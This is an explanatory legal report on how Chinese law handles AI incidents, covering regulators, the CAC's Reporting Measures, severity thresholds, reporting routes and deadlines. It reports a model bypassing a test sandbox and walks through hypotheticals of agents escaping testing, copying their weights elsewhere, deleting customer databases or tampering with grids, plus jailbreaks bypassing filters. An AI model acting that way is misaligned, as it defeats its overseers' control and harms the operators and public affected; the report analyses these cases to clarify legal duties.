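# AI incident reporting and emergency response in China

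## Who regulates AI and emergencies in China, and by what kinds of rules

China handles AI incident reporting and emergency response through a mixture of cybersecurity law, general emergency law, government plans and technical guidance. It has no single law on AI emergencies. If a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) caused serious harm in China, several rules would apply, though their drafters had hacked networks, leaked data, floods and factory explosions in mind. The company running the model would most probably have to report to the internet regulator under the rules on cybersecurity incidents. Who took charge after that would depend on what the model had damaged.

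In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the sandbox (a closed test environment) in which the British AI Security Institute was examining it, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If a model did the same on a Chinese company's servers and then disabled a bank or a power grid, at least four of the agencies below would have some reason to step in.

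### The agencies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and most public AI services, and it is the agency that AI companies deal with most. It is both a state body and a Communist Party body, with a single staff. As a state regulator, it issues rules, registers AI services and fines offenders. As a Party body, it is the working office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which is chaired by Xi Jinping and sets policy on the internet and cybersecurity. The Party role may matter more in an emergency, because a state regulator cannot give orders to a ministry of its own rank, but the office of a commission under Xi can call the ministries together and pass on instructions that they will follow.

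Two technical bodies work closely with the CAC. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, has been under the CAC since 2018. It monitors Chinese networks for attacks, issues warnings and helps operators contain the damage. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes much of the technical guidance on AI safety. In January 2025 it released a draft map of 24 current and future AI safety standards, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation with an office in Beijing. The draft includes plans for standards on loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

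The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecoms and the technology industry. It has its own AI standards committee, which dates from December 2024 and includes a working group on safety and governance. The legislature removed the minister, Li Lecheng, on 6 November 2026, according to *КМГ*, a Chinese state media report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа.

The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police, investigates cybercrime and checks whether operators protect their systems in proportion to the systems' importance. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) handles civilian intelligence and counter-espionage, and has begun to treat foreign models as a threat. Its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote on 13 September 2026 that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The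 Straits Times. The Ministry of Emergency Management (MEM) deals with earthquakes, floods, fires and industrial accidents. An AI incident would normally fall to MEM only if it had physical consequences, such as an explosion at a chemical plant after an AI agent tampered with the plant's control system.

No law hands AI emergencies to any one of these bodies, and their claims would overlap in a serious case.

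### Which documents bind, and whom

Official Chinese documents on AI differ greatly in legal force, and their titles don't reliably indicate it. Under the Legislation Law, laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee outrank regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, which outrank measures issued by a single department. A departmental measure must carry out an existing law or State Council decision, and the department may not create new duties for companies on its own authority. Technical standards rank below all of these, and most are voluntary. Practice guides and frameworks have no legal force of their own.

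| Kind of document | Example | Whom it addresses | AI in the text | Can the state enforce it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Cybersecurity Law (2017, amended 2025) | Network operators, state bodies | One article | Yes, with fines |
| State Council regulation | Regulations on protecting critical information infrastructure (2021) | Critical infrastructure operators and their regulators | None | Yes, with fines |
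| State Council plan | National Emergency Plan (revised 2025) | Governments and ministries | AI security among the risks to monitor | Only inside the administration |
| Departmental measure | Reporting Measures (in force since 1 November 2025) | Network operators | None | Yes, with penalties |
| Mandatory national standard | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content | Online services that generate or spread such content | Throughout | Yes |
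| Recommended national standard | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services | Providers of generative AI | Throughout | Not by itself |
| Practice guide | Generative AI Emergency Guidelines (2025) | Providers of generative AI | Throughout | No |
| Framework | Safety Framework (2024, 2025 and 2026 versions) | Developers, providers and users of AI | Throughout | No |

A network operator is anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, which includes AI service companies. The Reporting Measures, the CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, therefore cover model developers, although the rules contain nothing about models. According to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, both the organisation and the individuals responsible can be punished for a late, missing or false report, and under the amended Cybersecurity Law fines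 for the most serious violations go up to 10 million yuan for an organisation and 1 million yuan for a person.

Officials who neglect the National Emergency Plan are accountable to their superiors, but no regulator can fine a company for falling short of it. Among national standards, the prefix GB marks a mandatory standard and GB/T a recommended one.

Documents at the bottom of the table still have some practical effect. Before a company can register a generative AI service with the CAC, it has to assess the service's security using criteria from TC260. The documents could also matter in court. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, its first document devoted to them. Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》*, a legal commentary that reprints the guidance, notes that the court had to rely on existing statutes such as the Civil Code because China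 has no AI law. When judges decide whether a developer or provider was at fault, the court wants them to consider what it did to prevent the harm and what was technically possible. The guidance does not mention TC260's emergency guide here, but a company that had ignored the guide would presumably find it harder to show that it took reasonable care.

Most of China's AI-specific rules are at the middle level of the legal hierarchy. The rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI are all departmental measures, as Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explained in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview in the official newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报). He wants the legislature to eventually move algorithm registration, transparency duties and safety assessments to a higher legal level, so that they carry more authority and regulators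 can apply them more effectively.

### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

AI entered national law in October 2025, when the Standing Committee revised the Cybersecurity Law and added Article 20. The article, which is the law's first mention of AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, the state undertakes to support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical rules, strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight, and promote the use of AI in managing cybersecurity.

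Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* interprets the article as a policy signal that creates no new binding duties for AI developers. It bases this partly on the article's place in the law's second chapter, on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which covers what the state will do. Companies' duties and the penalties for neglecting them are elsewhere in the law. The wording also supports this reading, since the article names no specific danger, not even the use of AI for cyberattacks.

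Zhi Zhenfeng is more positive. In the 法治日报 interview, he calls the new provisions a solid legal basis for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI. The two views are partly compatible, because a department needs a law on which to base a binding AI safety measure, and Article 20 provides one. Inside Privacy also expects more specific regulations or technical standards to follow. Until they do, an AI company's enforceable duties in an emergency come mainly from its status as a network operator, and Article 20 does not change those duties.

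Another gap is that existing rules concentrate on companies that provide AI services and exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models, according to Concordia AI's summary of an article in *Science*. A frontier model that caused damage during internal testing, before public release, might therefore fall outside the rules for generative AI services. The Cybersecurity Law could still apply to the company if the event counted as a cybersecurity incident. The Chinese legal scholars and industry figures who wrote the article, among them the lead drafters of two unofficial "model" AI laws and a DeepSeek employee, suggest more caution with frontier models because of the "extreme risks" if someone misuses an open one.

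### How emergency response entered AI policy

The push to prepare for AI emergencies came from the Party leadership, mostly within a few months of 2025. In July 2024, a plenary meeting of the Party's Central Committee had already linked AI safety with national security. On 25 February 2025, the authorities released a revised National Emergency Plan that lists AI security among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies.

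Three days later the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials, held a study session on building a safer China. At these sessions the members examine a theme and the general secretary sets out what he expects of the administration. Concordia AI reports that the February session placed AI risks under "public security", together with disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drugs, and cybersecurity, and called for prevention before harm occurs. "Public security" here means the safety of the public at large, and the term gives the police ministry no special authority over AI. Grouping AI with these risks places it among the fields in which China already has emergency plans, drills and duty officers.

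The Politburo returned to the subject in April 2025 with a session on AI alone. Xi called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. This is the clearest instruction on AI emergencies from China's top leadership. On 22 September, TC260 published the Generative AI Emergency Guidelines. Concordia AI links them to Xi's demand and describes them as an adaptation of China's existing procedures for cybersecurity incidents. The guidelines are narrower than what Xi called for. They cover harmful content, data breaches and attacks on AI systems, mention AI-assisted cyberattacks only briefly, and leave out loss of control.

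Other documents cover loss of control, especially TC260's Safety Framework, and Xi has since addressed it in speeches. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he told the authorities to watch both the risks intrinsic to AI and those derived from it, and said that AI should "always remain under human control", as The Straits Times reported. He gave no procedure in those remarks for when control fails. The April 2025 instruction remains the one that officials can cite for emergencies.

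None of these statements binds a company. Ministries and standards bodies turn them into plans, guides and sometimes measures, and a company faces a penalty only under the measures.

### Whether a national AI law is on the way

The government has talked about an AI law for more than three years. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a discussion on a Stanford University site, reports that the State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards a draft. In March 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress promised only more legislative research. For a while it looked as if China would keep adding AI clauses to existing laws, as it did with Article 20.

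Official statements about a comprehensive AI law changed in tone in 2026. On 11 May the State Council's legislative plan for the year called for faster work on such a law, for the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee's plan, published the same day, was more reserved, listing AI among the projects for the relevant bodies to research and draft, with a review to follow if circumstances allowed. On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on the AI Law, according to *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), a report on the technology news site IT之家.

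Since September, China has promised more AI legislation but has not passed a law. On 3 November an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, said that China would accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The business news outlet Caixin (财新网) adds in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) that the country still has no unified national AI law. Wang also said that developers and operators must be open about safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, from the Vietnamese site Báo Mới. He spoke of transition periods and regulatory sandboxes to ease the burden on companies. His remark about disclosure, made at a press conference, creates no legal duty, but it suggests that a draft law may include incident disclosure.

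Three days later the Standing Committee closed a session in which an AI law could have appeared. 24 часа names four of the laws it adopted, on matters from Antarctica to cross-border corruption, and none of the four is about AI. The committee also amended the Emergency Response Law, the general statute on disasters and other emergencies, but the amendment has no bearing on AI. 新华社's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于修改《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》等十五部法律的决定* (2026), the official text from the news agency Xinhua, makes only one change to that law, replacing "county level and above" with "provincial level and above" in a reference to government departments in Article 29. The amendment took effect the same day, under the presidential order in 新华网's *受权发布丨中华人民共和国主席令（第九十号）* (2026).

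China's slowness in passing a unified AI law is partly strategic. Zhi Zhenfeng defends China's approach of writing narrow rules for pressing problems first and a unified law once conditions allow. He argues that AI applications differ so much between industries that an early comprehensive law would end up as a set of vague principles. This argument is reasonable for copyright or consumer protection, where courts and regulators can learn from many small cases. It is weaker for rare and severe incidents, which offer few cases to learn from and leave little time to settle who is responsible.

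Individual agencies also keep adding to the rules. In late November the National Data Administration, which sets policy on the use of data, asked for comments on draft opinions under which AI companies should set up emergency handling mechanisms and channels for user complaints. According to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), a Hong Kong financial news report, companies would have an incentive to comply because those that had followed the law and taken reasonable precautions could use this to reduce or escape liability. The draft concerns harmful output more than runaway systems, and even in final form such opinions would rank below a departmental measure.

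## Which AI events count as reportable cybersecurity incidents

An AI company in China has to report an accident to the authorities if it is a serious enough cybersecurity incident. Article 12 of the Reporting Measures defines these incidents, and grading guidelines in the annex sort them into four levels. Neither text mentions AI, so the company has to judge whether something its model did falls under them.

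### The definition

The CAC restated the Measures' definition of a cybersecurity incident in *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), its answers to reporters' questions on the news site Huanqiu. An event qualifies only if it both harms networks and information systems, or their data and business applications, and has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. The cause can be human action, a network attack, a vulnerability, a software or hardware defect or failure, force majeure or some other factor.

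The list of causes excludes very little. It is open-ended in Chinese, and CBL Translations' full English translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, makes this explicit with "includes, but is not limited to". The cause doesn't have to be an attack, so a flood in a data centre, an engineer running the wrong command and a faulty software update all qualify.

The harm has to be to a computer system or something inside it, but the law defines such systems broadly. Under the Cybersecurity Law, a network is any set of computers or other terminals that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges or processes information according to set rules, as the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun explains in *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*. The servers that run a model clearly fit this definition. User conversations and the model's weights (the numbers it learns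 in training) are data, and a chatbot is a business application.

The wider effect is the hardest condition to judge. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* points out that this condition limits the Measures to incidents that harm China's public interest, rather than every security problem an operator may suffer. If an AI coding agent wiped the files of one small design studio, it would harm the studio's data but hardly affect society or the economy. MIIT's trial plan for data security emergencies in industry and telecoms, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, also counts damage to the lawful rights of individuals and organisations, so the studio's loss could be a data security incident under MIIT's plan without being a cybersecurity incident under the CAC's rules.

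The definition in the CAC's draft of December 2023, as the consultancy Protiviti summarised it in *《网络安全事件报告管理办法（征求意见稿）》* (2024), covered harm to networks, information systems and data that had a negative effect on society. The final version added business applications, as well as effects on the state and the economy. Including applications matters for AI services because someone could disable a chatbot's safety filter without damaging a server or stealing any data.

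Incidents that involve state secrets follow separate rules under Article 13. An accident with an AI model on a classified government network would therefore fall under those rules, whatever its size.

### The four severity levels

The CAC modelled the grading guidelines on a voluntary national standard, GB/T 20986-2023, but operators must use the guidelines because they are an annex to the Measures. The table below follows the full English translation in Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), with one figure corrected. Each number is a minimum, so a case that exactly reaches it counts.

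| What the guidelines measure | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People whose utilities, transport, medical care, shopping or other daily life suffers | 100,000, or 30% of a city's population | 1 million, or 50% of a city's population | 10 million, or 50% of a province's population |
| People whose personal data leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
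| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Outage of critical information infrastructure | 10 minutes for the whole system, 30 minutes for main functions | 1 hour for the whole system, 3 hours for main functions | 6 hours for the whole system, 24 hours for main functions |
| Outage of official portals and key news sites | 2 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours (provincial portals, central news sites) |
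| Illegal content on a hacked site: time on the home page | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Illegal content on a hacked site: time on other pages | 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Illegal content on a hacked site: reposts | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Illegal content on a hacked site: views or clicks | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Leak or theft of sensitive state-defined data | "Important data", with a relatively serious threat to national security and social stability | "Important" or "core" data, with a serious threat | "Important" or "core" data, with a particularly serious threat |

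Below these, the "general" level covers incidents that pose some threat or have some effect but reach none of the thresholds. Latham & Watkins stress that the thresholds work independently, so an incident takes the highest level that any single criterion gives it.

The corrected figure is the number of people whose daily life must be affected for an incident to count as major. Morgan Lewis gives 10 million, which looks like a slip because it is also the figure for a particularly major incident. Latham & Watkins give 1 million, as does TechRadar's *The countdown is on*, citing the South China Morning Post. The sources also differ on how long an infrastructure outage must last to count as relatively large. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), which a Beijing law firm wrote for Japan's trade promotion agency, gives 30 minutes for a whole system and two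 hours for its main functions. Morgan Lewis, Latham & Watkins and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* all give 10 and 30 minutes, which is very probably right.

The CAC tightened the outage thresholds after the draft. China Briefing's *China’s Cybersecurity Regulator Issues Draft Measures on Incident Reporting* reports that an infrastructure failure would have become major after two hours, or six hours for main functions. Both limits are now half as long. But the CAC relaxed the population thresholds. Disruption to 10% of a city's population would have been enough for the relatively large level under the draft, while the final guidelines require 30%.

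Officials also have some discretion to depart from the numerical thresholds. Every incident level has an open criterion covering other incidents that pose a comparable threat to, or have a comparable effect on, national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. For illegal content, cyberspace or police authorities at provincial level or above can determine that it spread widely enough to qualify.

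The guidelines fit AI poorly in two ways. Their thresholds for illegal content apply when someone has attacked and tampered with a website or platform. If a chatbot produced banned content that a million people read, but nobody had broken into its systems, the company would have to use the open criterion or TC260's separate severity scale for generative AI. The guidelines also have no threshold for deaths or injuries. If an AI system that manages a hospital's drug orders failed and 20 patients died, the hospital would have to grade the failure by the number of people whose medical care suffered, the money lost or the open criterion. On the first two measures, the failure might not reach even the "relatively large" level.

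It is also unclear whether the failure of an AI assistant could count as a disruption of daily life. In Morgan Lewis' translation, that criterion covers "other work and daily life" and has no minimum duration, so an hour-long failure of a chatbot that 100,000 people use at their jobs might qualify. Latham & Watkins and Zhong Lun describe the criterion as covering essential services. Their narrower reading seems more natural because the list starts with water and electricity, though that reading will become less obvious as more hospitals and transport companies rely on AI.

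### A worked example

Suppose an engineer at a chatbot company accidentally leaves a database of users' names, phone numbers and conversations open to the internet, and strangers copy the records of 1.2 million people. The company directly loses 3 million yuan, the chatbot keeps running, and none of the data falls into the official category of important data.

The company first checks whether the leak meets the definition of a cybersecurity incident. It does, because human error caused the leak, the leak harmed data in the company's system, and a leak of this size plausibly has a negative effect on society, since the guidelines treat a million people as a serious number.

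It then checks the thresholds, starting with the highest. For personal data, 1.2 million is below the thresholds for a particularly major incident (100 million) and a major one (10 million), but above the threshold for a relatively large one (1 million). The loss of 3 million yuan is below the lowest threshold of 5 million, but the highest result counts, so the leak is a relatively large incident. The company has to report it, normally to the provincial branch of the CAC within four hours.

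The leak would have been a major incident if the database had held the records of 12 million people instead of 1.2 million, or if the company's direct loss had been 20 million yuan instead of 3 million.

Leaks are measured by the number of people affected, so five million leaked conversations from 400,000 users count as 400,000, and this leak would fall to the general level if no other criterion applied. The company might still have to notify the authorities and the users, because Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which JETRO's report quotes, sets no minimum number of people. It requires a company to take remedial steps at once and notify the responsible authorities and the people affected when personal data has leaked or may leak. The company doesn't have to notify individuals if its measures effectively prevent harm to them, but the authorities can order it to do so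 anyway.

According to JETRO's report, Japanese companies in China are fairly unlikely to have an incident at the "relatively large" level because they hold limited amounts of personal and important data. The same is probably true of a small AI company that sells a specialised tool to a few hundred factories. But the provider of a popular consumer chatbot could reach that level if a single misconfigured database exposed its users' data.

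### Whether minor incidents count

Lawyers disagree about whether operators must report general incidents. Latham & Watkins says the reporting deadlines don't depend on the severity level, so an operator would technically have to report even a general incident to the provincial CAC within four hours. According to Morgan Lewis, Zhong Lun and JETRO's report, the duty starts at the relatively large level. Under Latham & Watkins's reading, an AI company's compliance team would regularly have to report brief failures and small leaks, instead of filing a handful of reports a year.

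Some evidence supports Latham & Watkins. In its answers to reporters, the CAC said that operators must report when a cybersecurity incident occurs, and it listed the deadlines without naming a minimum level. The underlying duty in the Cybersecurity Law has no minimum either. Article 25 (Article 27 since the 2025 amendment) requires operators to report events that endanger cybersecurity to the authorities "as stipulated", according to the text reproduced in the Beijing police's scale of penalties, *违反《中华人民共和国网络安全法》处罚裁量基准*. The official incident report form, copied in JETRO's report, also has a box for the general level.

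The wording of Article 4 of the Measures counts against Latham & Watkins' reading. Under the article, an operator that learns of an incident must first grade it using the guidelines, then report it if it falls into one of the top three levels. CBL Translations renders these levels as "major, critical or significantly critical", where "major" is the level that Morgan Lewis calls relatively large. The deadlines come after this requirement and set out the procedure for those reports. Latham & Watkins' reading requires treating the deadlines as separate from the sentence that introduces them, and it leaves the list of three levels with no purpose.

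The CAC's answers are consistent with Article 4. They are a summary, and they tell operators to report "in accordance with" the Measures, which include the grading step. The CAC also describes the Measures as the special rules that spell out the duty in the Cybersecurity Law. The law's phrase "as stipulated" leaves details such as the minimum level to those rules. The minimum predates the final text, since the flow chart in Protiviti's summary of the 2023 draft already linked reporting to incidents at the relatively large level and above. The box on the form shows that the CAC will accept reports of general incidents, which is useful for an operator that reports early and later finds that the damage was small, but it doesn't create a legal duty to report them.

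Morgan Lewis' reading is therefore the better one, and general incidents are not reportable under the Measures, though they may be under other rules. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) notes that the primary reporting duties come from the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information and related regulations, and that the Measures add no new substantive duties. An industry regulator may set a lower reporting threshold, and an operator that suspects a crime must report it to the police in any case.

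A company with a borderline case has good reason to report it. The open criterion makes it hard to be sure that an incident is only general, and the Measures provide for heavier penalties if a failure to report leads to serious harm. They also allow leniency for an operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time.

### Harm that a model causes by itself

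The Measures cover damage by an AI system even without an attack. Suppose a cloud company lets an AI agent manage its storage, and the agent deletes several customers' databases to free up space. If the direct loss is 6 million yuan, the incident is classed as "relatively large". It would still be covered if the company argued that the model had behaved as its training shaped it to and so had no software defect, because the Measures' list of causes is open-ended and the harm to the data is the same.

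The same reasoning applies to critical infrastructure. If an agent shut down a power grid's control system for ten minutes, the operator would have a relatively large incident whether the agent had misread an instruction, followed a hacker's prompt or pursued some aim of its own.

Loss of control without visible damage is much harder to fit into the definition of a cybersecurity incident. A model could get out of its test environment, as Kimi K3 did in Britain, or copy its weights to an outside server and continue to run there. The company would still have its own copy of the weights, its servers would work normally and no customer would notice anything. It would be a stretch to argue that a system has been harmed once a program in it does what its operator has forbidden, since the definition requires both harm and a negative public effect, and Latham & Watkins observe that unauthorised access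 alone may not be enough.

Even if the CAC accepted the argument, the company would have trouble grading the incident. The escape would cause no outage, no leak of personal data and perhaps no measurable loss. It would rank above the general level only under the open-ended criterion of a relatively serious threat to national security or the public interest. The officials who apply that criterion would have to judge how dangerous the model was, and the guidelines don't explain how. A company could in good faith classify an escaped frontier model as a general incident and not report it.

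An outsider's theft of model weights is an easier case. The weights are data, and a thief who copies them has, in the ordinary legal sense, harmed data in the company's system. The incident's grade would depend on whether the state classed the weights as important data, or on the size of the direct loss. The guidelines contain no method for calculating that loss when the owner still has the original. If the cost of training counted, the theft of any frontier model would probably be graded particularly major.

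### Harm outside any network

The Measures do not cover the misuse of a model for biological attacks. If a user asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen more transmissible, gets a correct answer and causes an outbreak, there has been no cybersecurity incident, because the chatbot's servers, data and software are all intact. The number of people who fall ill makes no difference. The open criterion mentions particularly serious threats to national security, but it is used only to grade events that already meet the definition.

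A lawyer could argue that the case falls within the definition if the user had first jailbroken the chatbot, meaning used a manipulative prompt to get past its safeguards. The prompt would be the attack, and the disabled filter would be the harm to a business application. This reading is strained but defensible. It would also have the strange result that the company would have to report only if it had built a filter for the user to bypass. Fraud with cloned voices, or AI advice that leads a user to hurt himself, would fall outside the definition for the same reason as the pathogen case.

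Physical harm counts when it is caused through a computer system. If an agent tampered with a water plant's software and 150,000 people lost their water supply, the incident would be classed as "relatively large".

### Dangerous capabilities and near misses

If a developer finds during testing that its new model can break into banking software, it has no incident to report, although the authorities would surely want to know. The guidelines' definition of an incident requires harm to a system, and a capability that nobody has used has caused none. The guidelines also refer to incidents that "pose a threat", but the threat affects only the grade of an incident.

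For the same reason, companies don't have to report near misses. If an AI agent tried to switch off an electricity substation and an engineer cut its access in time, there would be no outage and no effect on society. If the agent had already changed some settings, this might count as a general incident, which the company wouldn't have to report either.

The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, could cover some of these cases. They require companies that process data over networks to report a risk in a network product or service, such as a security defect or vulnerability, within 24 hours if it threatens national security or the public interest. Latham & Watkins points out that this requirement, unlike the Reporting Measures, covers risks that have not yet caused any damage. The agent's attempt on the substation could fall under it if a flaw in the product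 caused the attempt, such as access controls that the agent could get around.

The rule fits dangerous capabilities less well. If testers found that a simple prompt disabled a public chatbot's safety filter, they could reasonably call this a vulnerability. But a model that is very good at designing pathogens or attacking banks has no defect in the usual sense, because it does what its developer built it to do, though to a dangerous degree. Before release, it may not be part of any product or service. A developer that kept such a finding to itself would be hard to punish under either set of rules.

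The law expressly covers near misses only for personal data, where Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies to leaks that may occur as well as to those that have. Companies can report other near misses voluntarily. The CAC's form lists latent security risks and abnormal events among the types of incident, so the developer of the bank-hacking model could report under one of those categories.

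## Who must report, to whom and how fast

An AI company in China normally has four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial branch of the CAC. The Reporting Measures set a deadline of one hour for incidents involving critical infrastructure and two hours for central Party and state bodies. Some press and legal summaries mix up these deadlines or confuse them with shorter ones that apply only to the authorities.

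### The three routes

On every route, incidents must be reported if they are at the "relatively large" level or above. The table is based on the CAC's answers to journalists. The last column gives the sum of the two deadlines.

| Whose incident | First recipient | Operator's deadline | Who passes on major and particularly major cases | Deadline for passing on | Longest time until the CAC knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
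| Operators, if critical infrastructure is involved | Sector regulator and police | 1 hour | Sector regulator, to the CAC and MPS | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Central Party and state departments and the units directly under them | The department's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | That office, to the CAC | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| All other network operators | Provincial branch of the CAC | 4 hours | Provincial branch, to the CAC; it also informs other provincial departments | 1 hour | 5 hours |

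The sector regulator is the authority in charge of the operator's industry, as JETRO's report explains. Its Chinese title, literally "protection work department", is hard to translate. CBL Translations uses "cybersecurity agency", and the law firm Hunton's *China Issues New Rules for Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* uses "data protection authority". A power company that relied on either translation might call the CAC first and fail to notify the regulator it has to inform.

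The Measures set no deadline for passing on reports of relatively large incidents, so these reports may stay with the province or the sector regulator. In CBL Translations' version, the provincial branch must forward every report within an hour, but the CAC's answers limit this requirement to incidents at the top two levels.

The deadlines for operators are upper limits, because operators must also report "at the first moment" where critical infrastructure is involved and "promptly" in other cases. A company that had all the facts after 20 minutes but waited until the end of the fourth hour could arguably still be late. According to Hunton, the deadline runs from when the operator discovers or becomes aware of the incident, so time spent grading the incident counts toward it. The Measures make no exception for nights or weekends.

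### Whom the half hour binds

The one-hour limit for reporting incidents applies to a network operator only if critical infrastructure is involved. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* says that all network operators must report serious incidents within an hour and the most critical ones within 30 minutes, but neither figure is right for an ordinary company.

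The 30-minute deadline applies to the sector regulator, not to operators. According to the CAC's answers, the regulator must inform the CAC and the MPS within 30 minutes of receiving the operator's report. Hunton reads the rule the same way. JETRO's report wrongly lists 30 minutes as the infrastructure operator's own deadline for major and particularly major incidents. A bank whose payment system collapsed would have up to an hour to report it, however bad the collapse.

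### Which route an AI laboratory takes

A private AI laboratory would normally take the third route. Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, would report to the CAC's Beijing branch within four hours. If the incident was major, the branch would have another hour to inform the national CAC.

A research institute directly under a ministry would take the second route and report to the ministry's cyberspace office. Hunton gives state-owned entities as an example of this group, but the CAC's wording covers only central departments and the units directly under them. A state-owned company that sells AI services would therefore probably report to the province, as its private competitors do.

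The first route could also apply to some AI companies. The CAC bases the deadline on whether an incident involves critical infrastructure, and its wording doesn't require the reporting company to be the infrastructure's designated operator. Zhong Lun also reserves the four-hour deadline for incidents that don't involve such infrastructure. A laboratory whose agent caused an outage while running inside a power grid's control system might therefore have one hour to report instead of four. Hunton and JETRO tie the shorter deadline to infrastructure operators, so on their reading the laboratory would have four hours. A cautious laboratory with customers in power or finance would plan for one hour.

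Who must report is less clear when a laboratory's model damages somebody else's network. Suppose an agent leaves its test environment and wipes a delivery company's servers. The delivery company clearly has an incident. But the laboratory's own systems are intact, and the Measures don't specify whether an operator must report harm its software causes elsewhere. The laboratory may know the cause hours before the delivery company does, so the authorities would lose time if it didn't report.

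Hunton also says that a Chinese company must report an incident abroad if it affects data the company sent from China. This would matter to AI companies that rent foreign servers, but CBL's translation of the Measures' 14 articles contains no such rule.

### What the reports must contain

Article 7 of the Measures lists what goes into a report:

1. the organisation's name and basic facts about the affected system;
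2. the time, place, type and level of the incident, the harm so far, and the measures taken and how well they worked (for ransomware, also the sum demanded, the payment method and the date);
3. how the incident may develop and what further harm it may cause;
4. a preliminary analysis of the cause;
5. leads for tracing the source, such as possible attackers, attack paths and vulnerabilities;
6. planned measures and requests for help;
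7. what the operator has done to preserve the scene;
8. anything else the authorities should know.

If the operator can't establish the cause, effects or likely course of the incident in time, it may send only the first two items and supply the rest later. Sources disagree on how much later. CBL Translations gives 24 hours and JETRO's report gives 72, while DLA Piper (2025) says "promptly" and Zhong Lun says "in a timely manner". A note on JETRO's copy of the official form also gives 72 hours, counted from the first report. The law firms' wording is probably closer to the article itself, with the form setting 72 hours as the practical limit. An operator that sends the missing items within 24 hours meets both fixed deadlines.

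The contents suit a website hack better than an incident caused by an AI model. They don't cover which model was involved, what tools and permissions an agent had, or whether copies of the model are running elsewhere. A laboratory would have to volunteer these facts under the last item. The form has boxes for several types of incident, including malware, attacks, data security, equipment failure and operations that break the rules, but none for AI. If an agent deleted customers' databases, the company would probably tick "data security".

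An operator must also report any significant new development during the investigation. It must send a closing report through the same channel within 30 days of finishing its handling of the incident. According to CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents*, the closing report covers the cause, the emergency measures, the damage, who was responsible, the corrections made and the lessons learned. The 30 days start only when the handling ends, so a long incident delays the report, and the report might never be due if a model had copied itself to servers that nobody could find.

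### Channels, contractors and the public

The CAC accepts reports through the 12387 hotline, a website, a WeChat mini program, CNCERT's WeChat account, e-mail and fax. The website and e-mail address use the domain of CNCERT, the national response team, so CNCERT probably sees reports sent through them early, even when the legal recipient is a provincial office.

Article 5 of the Measures requires an operator to use its contracts to make outside contractors tell it promptly about any incident they detect and help it report. The article gives contractors no reporting duty of their own. CBL Translations applies this to security and system maintenance firms, while Zhong Lun adds "other services", which could include a cloud provider or a company that supplies a model to a hospital. The Measures set no deadline in hours for the contractor. If a cloud provider noticed at noon that someone was copying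 a laboratory's files and told the laboratory at six, the laboratory's four hours to report would presumably start at six.

The Measures also encourage the public, both organisations and individuals, to report incidents at the relatively large level or above, and the CAC says all six channels are open to them. An engineer could therefore report an incident that her employer had hidden, but the Measures do not protect her from dismissal for doing so.

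### Parallel reports under data law

The same incident can trigger duties under other laws. Article 29 of the Data Security Law, quoted in a police notice of 31 October 2026, requires anyone who handles data to respond at once to a data security incident, tell users promptly and report to the authorities. Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law also requires the notice to state the types of data, the cause and possible harm, the steps the company has taken, the steps people can take themselves, and how to contact the company. Neither article sets a deadline in hours.

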